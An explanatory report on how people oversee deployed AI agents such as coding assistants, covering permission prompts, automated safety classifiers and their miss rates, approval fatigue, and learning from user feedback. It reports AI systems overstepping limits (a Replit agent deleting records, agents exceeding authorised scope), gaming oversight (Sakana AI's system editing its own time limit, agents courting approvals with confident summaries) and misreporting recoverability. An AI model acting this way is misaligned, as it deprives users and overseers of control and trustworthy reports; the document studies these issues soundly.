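# Human oversight of deployed AI models and its trade-offs with systems that learn from user feedback

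## How people steer a model that is already in use

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, called the overseer, watches the system while it runs, judges what it does, and can correct, override or stop it. The overseer is often the user and sometimes an employee of the company that runs the system. Companies test models before deploying them (releasing them for people to use), but tests cannot cover everything that may go wrong afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is especially true of AI agents, which use a model to carry out many steps on a person's behalf. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take.

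Oversight is meant to prevent alignment failures or limit the damage they do. An alignment failure occurs when a system could have done what the people concerned wanted or would endorse, but did something else. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, it is an alignment failure for the agent to delete the test that exposes the bug when it could have fixed it. If the agent fails because it cannot find the bug, the problem is a lack of ability.

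People can influence a deployed system directly, by acting on what it is doing now, or indirectly, through reactions that the developer uses to change how it behaves later. An ordinary task with a coding agent can involve both.

### One task with a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells, combines a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it gathers information, acts, checks the result and repeats, sometimes taking dozens of actions.

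Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. If the programmer has chosen Manual mode, the software pauses before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and shows a permission prompt, where the programmer can approve or refuse the action. The programmer can usually attach a note to the answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, some prompts also let the programmer waive further prompts of the same kind.

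A programmer who notices a coding agent rewriting the wrong file can press Esc to cancel the running action, and the agent then waits for a new instruction. The programmer can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which takes it up once the current action finishes. Pressing Esc twice restores an earlier state of the files, because the software saves a copy of each file before editing it. This cannot reverse a command that has already changed a remote database.

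Manual mode shows the steps most clearly, but recent versions of the product start in Auto mode, where an automatic classifier checks most actions and stops any that look risky. The programmer can still interrupt but no longer has to approve most actions.

At the end of a session, the software may ask the programmer how it went. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company cannot train models on answers to this survey and treats them as a measure of satisfaction. If the programmer has a personal account with the model-improvement setting switched on, however, Anthropic uses data from the session itself to train new models, and this can include corrections the programmer typed just to get the work done. It leaves out commercial customers' sessions unless they have chosen to provide them. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists a further exception for conversations flagged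 for safety review, which the company may use for purposes that include training models for its safeguards team.

### Acting now and changing later behaviour

Sometimes a single correction both changes what a system does now and provides feedback for improving it later. Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a warehouse robot that plans to stop at 1.5 metres until its operator overrides it with "1m instead". The robot replans immediately, and the software logs the override as a sign of what the operator prefers. They sketch this design but have not built a working system. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe a more everyday example, in which a developer studies how customer-service staff change an AI's replies and uses those changes to improve the model.

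The routes differ in when a person can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask whether that is before an output takes effect. If it is, the person can change that output. Someone who reads the logs a week later can only change future outputs, for instance by adjusting the system's parameters or having the developer retrain it.

Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. One common method is reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses or actions, and each receives a score. A training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the model moves towards whatever raises the score, whether or not that is what its designers intended.

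That score is the reward signal. When it comes from users, developers compute it from what people say, such as a thumbs-up, or what they do, such as keeping an edit or retyping a request. Each saved version of the weights is a checkpoint, which a company can deploy, or restore if a newer one behaves badly. (Anthropic's guide also uses "checkpoint" for saved copies of a programmer's files, which are unrelated to the model's weights.) To choose between two checkpoints, a company can run an A/B test, giving each version to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing the results. Because the groups are random, a large difference between them probably comes from the versions rather than the users.

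Adaptive optimisation means changing a system after release so that it scores higher on feedback gathered from its use. It does not require reinforcement learning. A company also does it by repeatedly running A/B tests on its users and keeping the version that wins.

These ways of steering a model differ in how quickly they work and how many people they affect. Pressing Esc takes effect immediately, but only in that session. If a programmer's session is used for training, the programmer has at most a small influence on a later model, but that model may serve a great many people who never gave feedback.

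### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. Baum and Laux make this loose metaphor more precise by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If the person is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without them, so they act as a gate. A person on the loop acts as a switch, able to change or stop a process that runs by default. The programmer is a gate for every edit in Manual mode and mostly a switch in Auto mode.

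"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission treats it as a synonym for "on the loop". Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) gives the example of a driver who changes the settings of a satellite navigation system during the trip. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase for a separate role, which is setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. The newer usage is more helpful because reading monthly statistics is quite different from standing ready to interrupt a system. It also makes the trade-offs between the roles clearer. Approving every decision gives the tightest control but is the slowest. Monitoring is faster but depends on sustained attention. Someone who reviews totals can cover a huge system but will learn late of harm to any one person.

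One person can hold several oversight positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence braking only by setting its sensitivity beforehand.

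Mixing the positions is almost unavoidable with agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It therefore recommends approval at defined points, monitoring and batch review for the rest, and more human attention to actions that are risky or hard to reverse.

A person who must click "approve" on every decision is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but they provide no oversight if they approve without looking.

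### Five roles for the user

The loop vocabulary describes a person's position but little of what they do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adds this detail by defining five user roles, ordered by how much the agent does without the user. Its running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Role of the user | Who does the work | How the user can steer | In the example |
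|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on demand | Full control of the workflow | The user opens a search engine, and the agent suggests queries |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the plan, divide the tasks, take over at any time | The user keeps the data analysis and hands over the reading |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause, request changes; no direct takeover | The user has the agent drop the data step from its plan |
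| Approver | The agent works alone until it hits an obstacle or a consequential step | Approve or refuse, supply passwords, say beforehand what needs approval | The agent proposes a report format and waits for a yes |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

The model, the tools and the request are the same in every row. This illustrates the paper's main argument, that developers choose an agent's autonomy (how far it acts without human direction or approval) and that it does not follow automatically from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

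Feng and colleagues' scheme describes a particular moment of use better than it describes a whole product, because real products do not fit neatly into one row. A Claude Code user in Auto mode answers few prompts, much like an observer, but can redirect the agent at any moment, which the scheme's observer cannot. The same user can also switch modes with a keystroke and so change roles in the middle of a task.

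Ladders of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort companies' agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. Baum and Laux find a weakness in a later version of that scale. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time. The scale counts this as one more step, although it changes the human's role from gate to switch.

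### Where the human in the loop comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase, as people now apply it to agents, to three traditions that each gave the human a different job.

In aviation, people oversaw automation to prevent harm. Liu and Xu recount how autopilots and electronic flight controls turned pilots from direct operators into people who adjust parameters and set limits. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

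In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human's job was to authorise attacks. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguished robots that attack under the supervision of an operator who can override them from robots that attack without any human input. It still counted some supervised robots as fully autonomous, because the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. A year later the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control", which by 2014 had become a central theme of United Nations discussions. According to Liu and Xu, the term still has no universally accepted definition.

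In machine learning, the human was a teacher. In active learning, a typical set-up, the software picks the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them so that the next version does better. The person only supplies training data and is not there to prevent accidents.

A user who answers an agent's permission prompt may, with one click, be catching a mistake, authorising an action and labelling an example for later training.

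### When the user is also the overseer

In a hospital, several people can share these jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who both uses an AI tool and oversees it, watching for errors and overriding wrong outputs. A clinical safety officer instead reviews patterns across many cases, and a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients.

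A private user has no colleagues to check an agent's work. In autumn 2026, companies released personal agents for consumers that can send email and make purchases through the user's own accounts. Someone who has such an agent buy a present and write to the recipient wants the errand done, but also has to check the seller, the price, the address and the wording of the message, perhaps with nobody else to look before the payment and email go out. Baum and Laux warn that making one person both user and overseer creates conflicts of interest and makes people more inclined to trust the machine's output. Their main remedy is a second, independent layer of oversight, which an office can arrange but a household generally cannot. The company behind the agent might provide one, but it would mostly be reviewing records after the agent had acted.

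Those records are valuable to the company. When a user refuses a purchase or rewrites an email, that reaction can be some of the best evidence available of what the agent got wrong. But once the developer trains on these reactions, or uses them to choose between versions, a system can learn to get favorable ones. An agent can gain more approvals by making better purchases, but also by writing confident summaries and simplified plans that give a hurried user less to object to, particularly a user with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many prompts.

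Mitchell and colleagues, who describe this danger, stress that it can arise without any developer intending it. It can arise whenever the measure, a user's approval, diverges from the goal, a correct action that somebody has properly examined. The developer then learns less from the approvals about the quality of the work, and the user who gives them is less likely to stop a bad purchase.

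## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the person answering it refuses harmful actions. In studies from 2026, people refused from about one in seven to three in four of the dangerous or unrequested actions they were asked to approve. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in how often such actions appeared and how much detail the prompt showed.

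### What each answer does

In Manual mode, Claude Code needs approval to edit files, run shell commands, or take most actions that use the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It can read files inside the project and run most read-only commands without approval.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent is about to run a project's tests. The approval prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, `npm test`, with four possible answers. "Yes" runs the command once. The second answer also runs it, and stops the software from asking again about commands that begin with `npm test`. The third runs the command and switches the session to Auto mode. The fourth is "No".

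If a programmer answers "No" without a comment, the agent normally stops and waits for instructions. If the programmer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and carries on with the task. A programmer can also add a comment to a "Yes", but the agent gets it only after the action has finished, so a comment such as "make a backup first" arrives too late.

### Rules that remove later prompts

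The "don't ask again" answer creates an allow-rule, a standing permission for one kind of action. For shell commands, the software normally saves the rule in a settings file for that code repository and applies it in every later session there. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

Users can also write their own rules to allow an action, always ask about it or deny it. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broad prohibition therefore overrides a narrower permission. For example, someone who denies every command for Amazon's cloud service cannot allow just the one that lists stored files.

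Allow-rules save time, but the user grants them while looking at one harmless case and cannot see the later cases the rules will cover. Some rules are very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allowed nearly as much. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

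Setting rules in advance does not necessarily make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action and blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, and blocked about 20 percentage points less.

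The permissive rules were not the main cause, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most decisions therefore still went to a prompt, where people approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment cannot show that. The comparison is also not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

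### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and takes this as a sign that many users click the prompts without reading them. In March 2026 the company had reported a figure of 93%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that reviewers are approving actions out of fatigue. If 999 actions in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all actions. Automated reviewers don't get tired, yet OpenAI says the one in Codex, its coding agent, approves around 99% of the requests it reviews.

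In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of fatigue. They interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests, then surveyed 107 others. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and about a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own habits. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of survey respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

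Surveys cannot measure whether that extra attention is enough. Researchers have to show people a dangerous request and record whether they approve it.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not what the evaluation measured. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it.

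Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose where in the session to place that command. If hasty testers were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, their haste would explain some of the decline.

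Fatigue during the session also cannot explain most of the failures, since roughly five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving commands from their daily work, and others may have read the command without understanding what it would do.

The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make Auto mode its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no project of their own to lose and less reason than an owner to know which files mattered. Both probably made them less careful than a programmer at work, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, which should be easier for a classifier to catch, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same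 sessions.

Even so, if programmers working on their own code caught three times as much as these testers did, they would still catch less than half of what the classifier caught. In a response titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that the classifier missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation.

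### Why other studies find better reviewers

People did considerably better in three other tests, none of them run by a company that sells a coding agent. In one, a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. In another, an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each.

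| Test | How common the bad requests were | Share people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half | 45% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | About a third | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt explaining the consequence | Half | 76% |

The rows measure different things. Yan's unrequested actions include a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to approve, while Anthropic's were plainly destructive. But the difference in how often such actions appear matters a great deal. The game warns its players about threats and makes a third of the commands dangerous, so they keep looking for them. A programmer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has little reason to expect a dangerous one. Anthropic's test is closest to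 ordinary use in this respect, and scalex.dev gives the high share of threats as the main caveat about the game.

The content of the prompt also matters. A request to send a file to an approved colleague can look fine even when the file contains details the user said must stay private, because the problem lies in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs that gave increasing amounts of help, each with a different group of 20 people. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth design combined the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, and people approved 24%.

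The last improvement is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the log and the joined-up statement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. It is clearer that people who saw the consequence approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people who saw only a description. They also took twice as long over a typical decision (33 seconds against 16) and refused slightly more harmless requests. Few programmers would spend half a minute on every command, so better prompts help most when there are few prompts.

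Accident reports provide similar evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. People don't usually post about sessions where nothing went wrong, so these counts don't measure how often prompts fail.

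Approvals that are unreliable as a safeguard are also poor evidence of what people want. In Anthropic's study, 910 testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a developer who treated approvals as preferences would have counted all 910 as wanting it to run. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue. This is a practical risk because some researchers want software to learn a user's permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 permission systems, one of which predicts permissions from the user's past decisions.

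### Why people reject plans

The same users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, according to Anthropic. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a plan before editing anything. The user can then approve the plan, ask for changes or rewrite it in a text editor.

Users can judge an agent's plan more easily than a single command. A plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language, and the user sees it before the agent has done the work, when changing course is easy. The user also knows what they were hoping to get, which no software can look up. To approve a single command, the user has to answer a narrower and often more technical question in the middle of something else, perhaps after dozens of other prompts that day.

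The 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch, though, because nobody planted dangerous plans to test whether users would notice them. "No, keep planning" is the normal way to request a revision, so many rejections may mean only that the user wanted something slightly different. People who use plan mode may also be those who most want to review, and plans may be wrong more often than individual commands.

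The figure does show that users will engage with a review that lets them shape the result. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing an entire approach, and reviewing a plan is a natural time to refuse an approach. Plan review cannot replace checks on the agent's actions, because an agent can carry out a sensible plan with a destructive command.

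### Handing the decision to a classifier

Auto mode's classifier is a separate language model. Routine actions, such as reading files, generally run without its review. For most others, the software sends the classifier the user's messages and a record of what the agent has done and now proposes to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) says that the company leaves out the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. A human approver who has been reading the agent's confident account of its work may be swayed by it.

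The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, reasoning in writing before making a final decision. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in order to have far fewer interruptions.

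After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, pause Auto mode and bring back the permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In March, the software ended a run if nobody was there to answer the prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, it instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

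This fallback helps when the classifier is too strict or the agent keeps attempting something it should not. It does not stop a dangerous action that the classifier approves, because no block occurs and the user is not alerted.

Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Otherwise, a rule that someone created months earlier to avoid prompts would also let those commands bypass the classifier. Rules that require the user's approval still produce a prompt.

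Other companies have made similar changes. In OpenAI's Codex, a second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, a restricted area in which commands can do only limited damage. OpenAI says this reviewer considers the user's intent and the action's likely impact. It keeps the reviewer separate because, it says, an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle. OpenAI reports that sessions with this reviewer stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Michael and Roesner, who tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, found that users often had to choose between burdensome prompts and automated reviewers that they couldn't see into or control very much.

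### How often the classifier is wrong

The March figures come from two different sets of actions. Anthropic measured the 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The 17% comes from 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised. About nine got through. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that employees refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

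In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company calls Auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated that advice in August when it made Auto mode the default.

The independent stress test *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a much higher miss rate, 81%, on deliberately ambiguous requests. A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests why such requests are hard. It tested the automated approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. Of the 143 actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, 132 broke a limit that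 appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the three approvers missed 8–26% of those actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents also improved, and none proposed an action outside the limits in 384 new runs that stated them. These limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions may not be.

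A human approver has an advantage here because the user knows whose files are whose without having to write it down, while a classifier can only guess. The user loses this advantage by approving actions without reading them.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database.

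Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in Auto mode. The difference persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester study, this data comes from real sessions with real consequences, but it is harder to interpret. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many it flagged in each mode. If a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged, auto mode's total would include many sessions in which the classifier had already prevented the harm, making its percentage look lower. The grader could also be biased, since it is a language model and may accept the same mistakes that the language-model classifier let through.

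Users also choose which mode to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from Auto mode to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. The comparison is consistent with Auto mode being safer, but it cannot show how much of the difference the classifier caused.

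### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A person reviewing each action by hand would catch about 1 of the 10 at the testers' rate of 13.6%. The classifier would catch about 9 at its rate of 89%, but it would also wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%).

The two catch rates come from the August study of planted commands, and the 0.4% comes from employees' sessions in March. The 10 dangerous actions are hypothetical. At the March miss rate of 17%, the classifier would catch about 8 of them, and it would do far worse on ambiguous requests.

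The example also shows that most blocks can be mistakes even when the classifier rarely blocks a harmless action. Only 9 of its 49 blocks are correct. After a wrongful block, the agent usually just has to try again, so this may be a good trade-off, but it makes the number of blocks a poor measure of safety. Vorwerck cites Gusto's finding that about 10% of sessions included a block as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, sessions of about 26 actions, all harmless, would produce the same 10%.

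A conventional approval prompt typically took 16 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, making 10,000 decisions manually would take about 45 hours. Having a person check everything the classifier allows would add very little protection if they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

A user can instead keep a few decisions and delegate the rest. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck about setting up Auto mode so that it does not approve messages to other people. Reducing the number of prompts will not be enough on its own, because many testers approved a dangerous command early in a session. The remaining prompts also need to show what the action would do and be about things the user can judge, such as a message's recipient and content.

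## Watching a running agent and stopping it

A user who stops approving individual actions can still watch the agent and interrupt it. This takes less effort than answering prompts, but nothing tells the user when to look, so they have to notice a problem themselves in time to act on it. In two small studies from 2026, people who checked an agent's finished work let through 46% of the faulty results in one study and 61% in the other.

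### From noticing a problem to acting on it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight as a cycle in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. Suppose a programmer has asked an agent to tidy a project folder. The programmer sees the agent listing files in a colleague's folder, realises that it may delete them, decides that this justifies an interruption and presses Esc. The programmer then goes back to monitoring, first checking whether the agent has already deleted any files.

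For this to work, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority and skill to act, while there is still an action that would help. A programmer can't stop the deletion if the log line mentioning the colleague's folder scrolls past too quickly to read, or if they notice it only after the deletion has happened.

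The framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until it seems enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who steps in at the slightest doubt will let less bad work through but will also stop more good work. Only clearer evidence or better judgement reduces both kinds of error at once.

### Five ways to intervene

| Intervention | With a coding agent | What it needs |
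|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the agent before it edits a shared file, then let it continue | A safe point to halt, and an agent that can resume |
| Redirect | Tell it to fix the code and leave the test alone | Time to spot the wrong approach before much work depends on it |
| Override | Replace its edit with your own | The skill to do that step yourself |
| Undo | Restore files it deleted | A saved copy and a reliable record of what changed |
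| Stop | End the run | A control that the agent cannot alter |

Most ways of intervening in a running system are milder than an emergency stop. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, reserves "intervention" for a temporary change after which the system resumes as before. The driver of a self-parking car might halt it while children pass, take the wheel to avoid the ground around a tree, or make the car keep a greater distance from that tree only. Herrmann wants such changes to end automatically and visibly, so that nobody forgets to switch back. Interventions should also be rare. If users have to keep correcting a system in the same way, somebody should reconfigure it.

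An agent must not be able to alter the control that stops it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a problem the company Sakana AI had in 2024 while testing a system for automated research. The testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

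Users can fail to undo an agent's mistake even when a copy of the data exists. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes an investor who was building software with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives. When the investor asked whether the records could be recovered, the agent wrongly said they could not. A user who relied on that answer would have given up on recoverable records, so information about what can be recovered should not come from the agent alone.

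### How users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most data on what users do outside a laboratory, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic sells the product it studied and used its own language model to classify the interactions.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Auto mode did not yet exist to screen these actions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

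Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check actions beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight.

One reason is that users who have switched off the prompts can no longer correct the agent by answering "No", so they have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five a day, and may have interrupted often from the start.

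Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

Even an interruption meant as a correction may be mistaken. Imagine two users who each watch 100 turns, 10 of which are going wrong. One interrupts five turns, all of which are going wrong. The other interrupts nine, but only four of them are going wrong. The second user has the higher interruption rate but catches fewer problems. Anthropic's data cannot show which user catches more problems, because nobody knows how many turns should have been interrupted.

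Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The company presents this as progress, and it may well be. But the number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight if fewer interventions by staff and more interruptions by customers both count as progress.

### Complex tasks and irreversible actions

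Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls from agents that other organisations had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People may find it impractical to approve every step of a long task. Experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also account for a larger share of the complex tasks.

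The true levels of human involvement are probably lower. When Anthropic checked its model's classifications, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but the model sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. Anthropic therefore calls the percentages upper bounds. However, it could not see any review that its customers did afterwards.

Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. This is encouraging for oversight by interruption, because people often interrupt an agent too late to prevent an action but in time to repair its effects. Still, that rate means one irreversible action in every 125 on average, and some agents take 125 actions in a single task.

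The average probably understates the problem for an agent that shops or sends messages. Software work made up nearly half the sample, and sampling by individual action gives extra weight to long runs of file edits, which are easy to reverse. Anthropic also looked at each action separately, so it could not tell whether several reversible steps had added up to something permanent. Some of the actions may have been simulations or tests.

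### What people miss when they check

Usage data cannot show what users failed to notice. Researchers can measure this only if they know which results are wrong.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), although the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

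Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often what they did could not reveal the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 cases. In five of those they did not recognise the fault, and in another four they recognised it but did not manage to fix it.

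Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a reason to doubt an inference one might draw from Anthropic's interruption data, that people become good overseers just by using agents a lot.

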